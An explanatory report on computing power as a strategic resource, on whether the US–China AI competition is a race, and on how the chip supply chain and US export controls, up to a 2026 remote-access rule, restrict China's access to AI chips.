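# Computing power as a strategic resource, and whether the United States and China are in an AI race

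## Compute, races and how the two came to be linked

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips that very few firms can make. Since October 2022 the United States government has restricted which of those chips Chinese buyers may have, and American officials commonly justify this by saying the two countries are in a race. People disagree about whether "race" is the right word, and the disagreement matters because a government that thinks it is racing has reasons to hurry and to distrust its rival.

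### What an AI chip does

The AI systems at issue are mostly large neural networks. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, plus instructions for combining them with whatever the user types in. These instructions consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions on big grids of numbers. Within each step, few of these calculations depend on one another, so a machine can do many at once. An ordinary processor has at most a few dozen powerful cores, which suit long chains of steps where each depends on the one before. An AI chip, most often a graphics processing unit from the American company Nvidia, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units working at the same time. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations (a million billion) a second at the precision common in AI training. It can reach that speed only if data arrives fast enough, so stacks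 of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit right beside the processor.

Developers use these chips to train models and to run them. Training begins with parameters set to random numbers. The model predicts the next word of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats over trillions of words. Running the model, which engineers call inference, does not change the parameters. A user sends a question, and the chips compute a reply one word or piece of a word (a "token") at a time.

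The line between training a model and running it has blurred. Developers now also train models by having them attempt problems many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, so much of training consists of running the model. "Reasoning" models also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply, which makes them more expensive to run.

### How analysts count compute

Operations measure work done. By a rule of thumb that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because working out the corrections costs roughly twice as much as making the guess did:

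training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Take an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. Training it needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in practice. At 40 per cent of it, a single H100 would need about 475 years and 10,000 of them a little over 17 days. A reply of 1,000 tokens from the finished model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, in principle half a second of one chip's time. That sounds negligible until the model has customers: at 100 million such replies a day, running it uses up as much compute in 300 days as training did. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count.)

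Operations are a good measure of the computing used in a single training run. A company or country owns chips of different makes and generations, so analysts measure its total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. They usually convert using the ratio of the chips' rated speeds. Nvidia's older A100 does a little under a third as many operations a second as the H100, so 100,000 A100s equal roughly 32,000 H100-equivalents.

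The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100 by arithmetic speed. But its memory delivers data faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a large model. An H20 is therefore worth more to a company running models for customers than the 0.15 ratio suggests.

### Frontier models, AGI and two meanings of superintelligence

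A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are harder to define. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, gives the common usage, in which AGI has human-level cognitive abilities and superintelligence surpasses them. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* adds that AGI would match people across a wide range of tasks, while a superintelligence would exceed them in essentially every intellectual field. There is no agreed test for either, which matters because people who speak of an AI race often mean a race to one of the two.

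The US government recently made the problem with the second term worse by changing its official language. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites and reports. Statutes and older documents keep the old words. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that the new term covers exactly the technologies in the existing statutory definition of AI, and the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a separate legal definition for it. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will also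 make the term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge in court.

So an American official who now speaks of leading in "super intelligence" may only mean leading in AI of any kind, including spam filters. Researchers still use the single word "superintelligence" in its older sense.

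### Competition, race, arms race

Writers on the United States and China use "competition", "race" and "arms race" almost interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. In a competition, rivals try to do better than each other, and nobody has to win for good. Carmakers, for example, compete for decades without a final winner. A race has a finish line and a prize for being first, so a runner-up who arrives a month late loses something that no later effort can recover. An arms race is a mutual build-up of weapons, in which each side adds to its arsenal because the other does. It need not have a finish line. The United States and the Soviet Union built warheads for four decades, and neither would have won by reaching a particular number.

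Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, objects to the racing metaphor because it implies a finish line, a winner and a loser, and perhaps a decisive edge for the winner. He quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, who very much wants the United States to come out ahead but rejects the word "race" because he sees no clear end point. Wang would rather talk about winning "the AI future", by which he means building power stations and factories as well as good models, and getting ordinary firms to use the technology.

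Roggeveen's example is the atomic bomb. The race to build it during the Second World War was real, because the war would have gone differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built it first. It is much less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made such a difference in the Cold War. The weapon was the same, but the rivals were in a different kind of struggle, so whether AI is a race depends on more than the technology.

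Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports that scholars tend to agree that "arms race" does not fit AI as a whole, chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy and not a specific weapon system. She cites only two works for this, so scholars may agree less than she suggests. The reasoning still holds up reasonably well. The same data centre can translate contracts and help to plan air strikes, so a government that sees its rival building more of them cannot tell how much of the growth is for military use. If every new data centre counted as partly a weapon, power stations and steelworks would too, and "arms race" would no longer distinguish arms from other industrial capacity.

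The scholars in Hatz's review do accept the term "arms race" for some military uses. A technology race can contain an arms race in, for instance, drones that select their own targets or software that picks out people and vehicles in surveillance video. The Pentagon has pursued such software since 2017 under the name Project Maven. These systems resemble warheads more closely, since each side's armed forces buy them to beat the other's.

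### How the race framing entered policy

The race framing describes AI competition as a contest that one side wins by reaching a finish line first. It entered policy over about eight years and became linked to chips partway through that period.

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan with dated targets. China was to be level with the leading countries by 2020 and the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth about $150 billion. The dates made a strong impression in Washington. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that China would lead in AI by 2025. (It did not: Wang's letter of December 2025, which the Lowy Institute piece quotes, still put China behind, though "not by years".)

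In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Schmidt as its chair. In its final report of March 2021, the commission linked the rivalry with China to chipmaking. It warned that China could take the lead in AI, and recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead in chipmaking, partly by keeping advanced manufacturing equipment out of Chinese hands. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that it should be as large as possible. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department issued the first broad export controls on advanced AI chips, requiring a government licence to sell them to China. The controls came almost two months before ChatGPT was released, so public excitement about chatbots cannot have been the cause.

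On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American one then on general sale, and let anyone download its parameters. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. R1 probably strengthened existing talk of an AI race rather than prompting the American action plan of that summer, since Trump signed the executive order commissioning the plan on 23 January, before the markets reacted.

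The plan was published on 23 July 2025 as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an excerpt with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reproduces its first sentence: "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The drafters write that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain economically and militarily. On the government's website, under *AI Action Plan*, the military benefits are called "security benefits". The drafters then compare the contest to the space race, which America won, and call the plan a "roadmap to victory".

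These opening sentences name no opponent. *America's AI Action Plan*, the official summary, mentions China twice, once for how quickly it has expanded its electricity grid and once in a heading about Chinese influence in international bodies. Readers such as Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, still had little doubt that the subject was the race with China.

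The finish line in this race is harder to identify than the opponent. Dominance and the largest ecosystem are positions that a country can hold one year and lose the next. The comparison with the space race suggests an endpoint like the Moon landing, but the plan names no equivalent for AI. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the commentators at CNAS, raised a different problem. He saw a tension between talk of American dominance and the aim of having allies build on American technology, since those allies already worry about depending on it.

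The plan treats compute as essential to both the economy and new military capabilities, and describes denying it to adversaries in the race as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". It cites the need to innovate faster than competitors as a reason to dismantle regulation. Its pillars, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in plain text, also include federal research on understanding and controlling AI systems. The plan calls for this research because engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes it hard to trust a model where lives are at stake.

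This leaves two separate questions. The first is whether the competition between the United States and China is a race, with a finish line and a prize for crossing it first. The second is what changes if people believe it is. A government convinced that it is racing may cut short its safety testing or turn down talks with its rival, even if there is no finish line.

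## What makes compute a strategic resource

Whether or not they are racing, the American and Chinese governments both treat AI chips as too important to leave to ordinary trade. Governments have said the same about many goods, sometimes with little justification. In 1986, when many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them, the Commerce Department reported a trade deficit in "high-tech" industries. The total included weighing scales and cash registers because they were in the same industrial category as computers. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) uses this example to argue that officials need a clearer idea of what makes goods strategic, and proposes one.

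### The strategic-assets formula

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is what an asset contributes to a country's economy or armed forces. An externality is an effect on other people that the buyer and seller ignore because neither bears it. Nationalization, which here does not mean state ownership, is how much that effect helps or harms one country relative to its rivals.

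Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores close to zero on one of them is not strategic, however high it scores on the others. Infantry need machine guns, but almost any country can make or buy them, so they don't require attention from the top of government. A brewing technique might give its first users a lasting advantage, but beer adds too little to national power. Basic medical research is very important and firms underinvest in it, but its results also help rival countries. The formula serves as a checklist rather than a calculation because none of the factors has a unit of measurement.

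Ding and Dafoe focus mostly on the externality, which they divide into three kinds. A *cumulative* externality arises where early producers gain experience and scale that newcomers cannot match, so firms hesitate to enter without state help. An *infrastructure* externality arises where a technology makes many other industries more productive but its makers collect only part of the benefit, as with nineteenth-century railways. A *dependency* externality arises where a country relies on a few suppliers who might stop selling, and each importing firm considers only how a cut-off would harm its own business, so nobody considers the harm to the country.

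AI chips are important if AI matters as much as the American and Chinese governments believe. They also involve every kind of externality. Only a few firms have the money and experience to make the chips, and many other industries use them. An American cloud company that orders chips made in Taiwan considers price and delivery dates, but has little reason to protect the whole economy from the effects of a war there. A chip designer that sells to a Chinese laboratory earns the revenue, but the United States bears any military harm that results.

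Compute is harder to score on nationalization. The chips themselves score well because each can be in only one country at a time, but the benefits of using them may spread to other countries. A drug that researchers find with American chips can cure Chinese patients, and a developer that publishes its model's parameters lets every country use the trained model.

### How chips differ from oil

Compute is usually compared to oil. In EconoFact's *Are Semiconductors the New Oil?* (2022), an interview with the historian Chris Miller about his book *Chip War*, the host quoted the economist Larry Summers's suggestion that chips may be to this century what oil was to the last. Miller confirmed that China was by then spending more on importing chips than oil.

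Oil scores high on every factor in the formula. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, had to decide whether its ships should burn coal or oil. Oil would make them faster and extend their range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries. By Ding and Dafoe's account, Japan later relied on the United States for 80 per cent of its oil, and the American embargo of 1941 had devastating effects on its armed forces.

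An embargo on chips takes effect more gradually than an embargo on oil. Oil can be burned only once, and a modern economy uses so much that it cannot easily store enough to last, so a shortage begins when the reserves run out. Chips keep working for years, so a country that loses its supply still has the chips it already bought and is hurt only as they fall behind newer ones.

AI chips fall behind quickly, whereas oil from a five-year-old reserve burns about as well as new oil. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years, so a rival that spends the same money on new chips five years later gets four to six times as much. Developers' needs grew even faster, with the training compute of notable models doubling about every six months from 2010 to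 2023. At that pace, a stock of chips just big enough to train a leading model is a quarter of what the job requires a year later.

Advanced chip production is also more geographically concentrated than oil production. Oil lies under many countries, so a buyer who loses one supplier can usually find another at a higher price. By Miller's figure, Taiwan made 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors in 2022, and replacing that supply would be slow and expensive. A new chip factory can cost $25 billion and stay at the cutting edge for a couple of years, he writes in *When the Chips Are Down* in The British Army Review, while an American aircraft carrier costs $10 billion and should serve for half a century.

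Unlike oil reserves, chip factories don't depend on a country's geology. Taiwan has them because people invested there for decades, and a country that loses access to chips can try to build its own industry. Miller estimated in 2022 that China had probably spent hundreds of billions of dollars in subsidies on this effort over the previous decade.

### The four properties of compute

A government may regard something as strategic and still be unable to control it. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to control than the other things AI developers need, which are data, algorithms (the methods and program code behind a model) and skilled people. They write mainly about regulation, such as finding out who is training dangerous models. But whatever lets a government regulate chips at home also helps it to withhold them from a rival. They rate each input on four properties:

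| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply chain | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Compute is detectable in large amounts because of the power and space it requires. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and because two users cannot have the same computing time. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speeds, and some researchers hope to verify international agreements this way. Its supply chain is concentrated because one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips,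 using machines that only one Dutch company sells.

Data and algorithms are harder to withhold because people can copy them. Once a researcher posts a paper or dataset, readers can easily share it, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Still, the "medium" ratings in the table seem fair because a company can keep its datasets private, and Sastry and colleagues expected leading developers to become more secretive about their methods too, as OpenAI did between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

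The case for treating compute as a strategic resource weakens once a model is trained, because the model is a file that can be stolen or published. Another country can then get the product of thousands of chips without getting the chips. Running the model for millions of users still takes a great deal of compute, but running one copy takes relatively little. Detection also has limits, because a satellite photograph can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are calculating, and a government that expected inspection might build its data centres underground.

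### Three routes from chips to national power

Chips add to a country's power through its industry, its AI systems and its weapons.

The industrial route became visible during the chip shortage that followed the pandemic. In the summer of 2022, General Motors had almost 100,000 vehicles in storage, waiting for parts. Miller told EconoFact that chipmakers had produced more in 2020 than in 2019, and output grew by double digits in 2021. Demand had grown faster. An actual fall in supply, for instance from a blockade of Taiwan, would do far more damage.

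A country can also lose its lead in chips. In the 1980s Japanese firms overtook American ones in memory chips, and the US government responded with trade restrictions and a subsidised research consortium. In a review of *Chip War*, Flamm (2024) notes that the American share of the world chip market later rose past Japan's again. American firms recovered largely by selling products other than memory chips, such as microprocessors.

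AI is the newest reason compute matters strategically. Models have become more capable as developers have used more compute, and a country with more chips can also run more copies of them. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used in notable training runs grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. At the rate they give for chip price-performance, the computing power a dollar could buy grew only about 35 to 90 times over the same period. Most of the remaining growth seems to have come from buying many more chips, so a country that cannot buy them in bulk would struggle to keep up even if it had the latest design.

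### Weapons: the Cold War chip case

Miller began his research by asking why the Soviet Union could build atomic weapons and put the first person in space but never mastered computing.

American chipmaking grew out of military demand. The first big order for chips was for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the second was for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. In the 1970s American planners, who believed they faced larger Soviet forces, adopted an "offset strategy" of making up for smaller numbers with better electronics. A guided bomb needs chips to sense its position, receive information and steer, and one bomb that hits a bridge can replace many that miss. By the 1980s, according to the Hoover Institution's summary of a talk by Miller, Soviet defence officials feared that precision weapons with ordinary explosives might disable their nuclear forces.

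*The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) describes how Soviet planners in 1970 ordered a 260 per cent increase in computer production over five years. To keep up, the Soviet industry pirated the design of IBM's System/360 for its Ryad computers, but it could not build enough of them. The government then bought Western machines and stole what it could not buy, while the United States and its allies ran an embargo through a committee called CoCom.

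The Soviet Union had succeeded in copying the atomic bomb, and a 1945 design was just as destructive in 1949. Copying worked less well for chips because they kept improving. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, so a perfect copy that took four years to produce had a quarter as many transistors as the newest chip. Soviet copyists also needed a growing list of specialised machines and materials. Scale was another disadvantage, since the cost of each chip falls as a factory makes more of them, and American firms had what Miller, quoted in Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, calls a "vast civilian market". The article adds that the CIA made sure many of the American chips reaching Soviet engineers were faulty.

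In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told the American journalist and former official Leslie Gelb that the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American arms "for a generation or two", because modern arms depended on computers. Gelb published the remark nine years later, from memory of an off-the-record conversation, so the wording may not be exact. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used precision weapons to disrupt Iraqi command and control, much as Soviet theorists had predicted such a war would be fought.

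### Weaponized interdependence

CoCom restricted a Soviet economy that already traded little with the West. China buys chips and chipmaking machines from the same international supply chain as other countries, which gives other governments a different kind of power over it.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, explain that many global networks concentrate power because nearly everybody uses the same few hubs. Banks, for example, send one another payment instructions through SWIFT, and each bank has a reason to join because other banks already use it. A state with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect, as when Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT in 2012.

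Farrell and Newman say the state needs both effective legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use it. The United States appears to meet both conditions in chips. Miller said that most of the chips China imported in 2022 came under American export restrictions, including chips from Taiwan and South Korea, because their makers used American design software or machines. The Commerce Department already had an office for issuing export licences.

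Miller thinks people overstate how much export controls slowed the Soviet Union, yet he writes that they could be devastating against China. Flamm wonders what changed. Going by Flamm's own figures, the answer may be that far fewer firms are now at the leading edge, which makes the industry much easier to close off. In 1965 there were 17 American producers of integrated circuits, and a leading production line cost about $1 million. By 2001 roughly three dozen firms worldwide were at the leading edge, with factories costing $2 billion. Flamm now counts three, with factories costing about $15 billion.

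Using a choke point has drawbacks, though. Ding and Dafoe put the American share of the world market for chipmaking machines at around half in 2020. If American firms stop selling to China, Japanese and European competitors can take the orders and spend the money on better machines. Washington would then be exploiting China's dependence at the expense of American firms' cumulative advantage. China also has more reason to fund its own industry once it has seen the harm dependence can do.

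### The diffusion theory

The argument so far assumes that power goes to the country that controls the best chips. Ding himself presents the main challenge to this assumption in his later book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that economic power passes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, most widely through its economy, even if another country invents the technology or leads the industry that produces it.

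In the older view, great powers rise by dominating innovation in a few leading sectors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* compares that view to a sprint and Jeffrey Ding's to a marathon. Princeton University Press's page for Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, quotes a New Yorker writer's summary of some of his evidence: American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries credited with making the United States the world's leading economy.

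Diffusion is slow because a new technology needs other inventions and people who know how to use it. The steam turbine, which was crucial to electrifying factories, arrived about a decade after the dynamo. Ding therefore focuses on how well a country's institutions spread new methods among ordinary firms. In his interview with The Wire China, he argued that the United States is better at this than China, though China's AI policy strongly emphasizes adoption.

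Jeffrey Ding's theory has roots in "The Logic of Strategic Assets," his paper with Allan Dafoe. The two already thought that AI's infrastructure effects mattered most and that dependency on chips was getting disproportionate attention.

Adoption also requires chips, however. A hospital that uses an AI system every day needs compute every day, and Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI compute went into running models rather than training them. So an embargo might slow adoption too. But many users can manage with older chips and smaller models, and they do not need their own country's firms to make either. If Ding is right, a large and cheap supply of adequate chips matters more than having the biggest training cluster. His evidence comes from industrial revolutions that lasted decades, and it would be a poor guide if AI advanced so fast that a lead of a year or two was decisive.

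### Testing both views on the Soviet Union

The Soviet defeat in computing does not by itself show whether controlling the best chips matters more than diffusion, the spread of computing through the economy. The Soviet Union was behind in chips and slow to use computers, so we would expect it to struggle either way. The two views differ over where the damage should begin. If control of the best chips is what counts, the Soviet armed forces should have gone without them. If diffusion is what counts, the country would have fallen behind even if its armed forces had good chips, as long as the rest of the economy did not.

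Flamm's evidence fits diffusion better. In declassified reports, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union obtained enough foreign equipment and materials to meet its military needs, at very high cost, while civilian industry suffered most from poor quality and shortages. In the mid-1980s, the National Security Agency found bugs in typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. The bugs dated back to the mid-1970s and reportedly contained circuits that were state-of-the-art at the time.

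Political decisions unrelated to any embargo also kept computers from spreading in the Soviet Union. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a Soviet military computing pioneer, proposed that the armed forces share their computers with civilian economic planners over a network. Leese recounts that the military rejected the idea and that Kitov lost his post and his party membership. Ogarkov complained to Gelb that American children played with computers while his own ministry did not have one in every office, and said that the Soviet system could not make them widely available.

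The evidence on weapons is less favourable to the diffusion theory. An arsenal of guided bombs needs thousands of excellent chips, while an embassy bug needs only a handful. Miller told The British Army Review that supply problems dating from the 1970s had limited Russia's ability to make such components in volume. He cited estimates that at least 80 per cent of the munitions the Russian air force used in Syria were unguided. A state can apparently get the best chips for its spies and still lack enough for its army. But the American army had enough partly because civilian customers bought so many, so even the military result depended on how widely people used chips.

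The Soviet case therefore supports the view that the USSR failed economically because technology did not spread through its economy, and militarily because it lacked access to chips in volume. Neither lesson fully applies to China, which has the huge civilian electronics market that Soviet chipmakers lacked.

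## The chip supply chain and how states restrict access to it

China's chipmakers have plenty of customers at home, but they need machines and memory that only a few foreign firms can supply. How easily China could replace those firms varies by stage of production.

### From design software to finished wafer

An AI chip begins as a description of what it should do, written in a specialised programming language. Design software turns the description into a map of transistors and the wires between them. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so nobody could draw or check the map by hand. Three firms dominate the market for this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned business run from the United States. Chinese firms such as Empyrean sell tools for parts of the design process, mostly for older kinds of chip. In late May 2025 the US government told the three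 dominant firms to stop selling to China without a licence, then withdrew the order about five weeks later during a trade truce.

Chinese companies are stronger in chip design. Huawei designs the Ascend AI processors, and its smaller rival Cambricon says it has built its chips and their basic software around its own instruction set, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

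A factory then prints the map, one layer at a time, onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines etch away material where the pattern allows it and deposit new material in its place. The factory repeats this dozens of times, and a wafer takes roughly three months to finish.

Finer patterns generally need light of a shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). They produce it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines must keep it in a vacuum and direct it with mirrors instead of lenses. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories own many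 older machines, which use light of 193 nanometres. These machines can print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra pass takes time and adds errors.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Tao interviewed, said the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck. China does better with other chipmaking machines. Its largest equipment maker, NAURA, sells etching and deposition tools.

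TSMC of Taiwan runs the factories that make Nvidia's processors. Samsung and Intel also make leading-edge chips, but they have far fewer outside customers for AI chips. China's main contender is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), whose best-established advanced process is comparable to one that TSMC introduced in 2018. AI processors are hard to make in a factory that is still refining its process because they are so large. Only about sixty H100 processors fit on a wafer, and a single flaw can ruin a processor.

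SMIC reported capacity of about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026 (converted to eight-inch wafers), a tenth more than a year earlier. That total includes simple chips for cars and household appliances, so it is a poor measure of how many AI processors SMIC can make.

### Memory, packaging and the data centre

The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which manufacturers make by stacking eight or more memory chips and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary working memory, is developing its own HBM but started years behind them.

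A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon, with wiring fine enough to carry huge amounts of data between them. TSMC does most of this work as well. Tao reports that a Chinese company, Jiangsu Changjing Electronics Technology, has developed this type of packaging for high-performance computing, but does not say how much the company can produce.

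Packaging and memory get less attention than lithography but have recently mattered more to the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited the output of AI chips in 2025, while logic dies, the processors cut from the wafer, did not. Another factory for logic dies would therefore not have increased the supply of finished AI chips that year. China could likewise solve its lithography problem and still have too few AI chips because it lacked memory.

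Finally, manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers, and a data centre operator connects thousands of them with fast networking equipment. China needs the least outside help at this stage. According to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, the country has spare electricity and the political will to build data centres very quickly, but it lacks a home-grown source of computing power to put in them.

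### How an export control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the country's export rules for chips. Some rules depend on the goods, and sellers need a licence to send anything above BIS's published technical limits to certain countries. Other rules depend on the buyer. The best-known list of buyers is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that suppliers may not sell controlled goods to without a licence. BIS can also require a licence because of how the buyer intends to use the goods, if the seller knows or has good reason to suspect that use.

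Exporters can still sell chips that require a licence if BIS approves their applications. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", applicants should expect refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome to officials. The US government can therefore change how many chips reach China without changing which chips need a licence.

For AI chips, the main technical limit is a score:

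total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations a second × length in bits of the numbers used

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by the length roughly cancels out the difference. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20's TPP is about 2,400.

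The foreign direct product rule extends these limits to goods made abroad. Without it, they would achieve little, since an Nvidia chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese customer without entering the United States. The rule covers a foreign-made item if certain American technology or software went into making it, or if it came from a plant that relies on American equipment, as TSMC's plants do. The version for advanced AI chips applies to factories anywhere in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a chip stays under the rule after someone builds it into a foreign-made server. A foreign company that ignores the rule risks being put on the Entity List, which could cut a chipmaker off from the equipment it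 needs to make chips.

### From the first controls to the diffusion rule

The controls of October 2022 targeted China's ability to buy advanced chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors, according to the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The limit for chips was based on both processing power and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections, which put them under the limit even though their processing power was much the same.

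In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection speed test with a test of "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) notes that the update also extended licensing to 43 countries, to make it harder to route chips to China through third parties. BIS restricted more chipmaking machines too, apparently to match new Japanese and Dutch rules. Without those rules, Japanese and Dutch firms could have sold China what American firms no longer could.

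In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory and added two more foreign direct product rules. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) describes the aims of that round as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

A month later, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued its last and most ambitious restriction, the "AI diffusion rule", which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a system of tiers, with 18 favoured countries at the top and limits on how much computing power many others could import. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but days before then the Trump administration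 announced that it would not enforce the rule. It later said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

The controls of 2022 and 2023 still restricted sales to China after the administration dropped the diffusion rule. In April 2025 the administration stopped exports of the H20 to China, and in July it told Nvidia that it would allow them again.

### H200 licences and the guidance of May 2026

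On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and faster memory. It was then one generation behind Nvidia's best chips, but had more than six times the processing power of the H20.

BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below certain performance limits. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) gives the limits as a TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's American rival AMD, falls just within them with a TPP of about 20,900, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed them. The rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), also caps sales of a chip to China at half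 the volume sold to customers in the United States.

Under case-by-case review, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips that companies asked to send to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

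China received far fewer chips than the approvals allowed. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had started but were very few, and Nvidia has since said that it no longer ships the H200 to China.

Meanwhile, many exporters were unsure which older rules still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even when the buyer is in a country that faces no chip restrictions. The guidance confirmed a requirement that BIS had first imposed in November 2023. In June the government extended export controls to some AI models.

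### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Export controls left unclear whether a Chinese company could rent American chips that stayed in another country. The 2023 rules barred exporting chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rules did not expressly cover selling computing time to such a company. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly by selling computing time to Chinese companies. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026.

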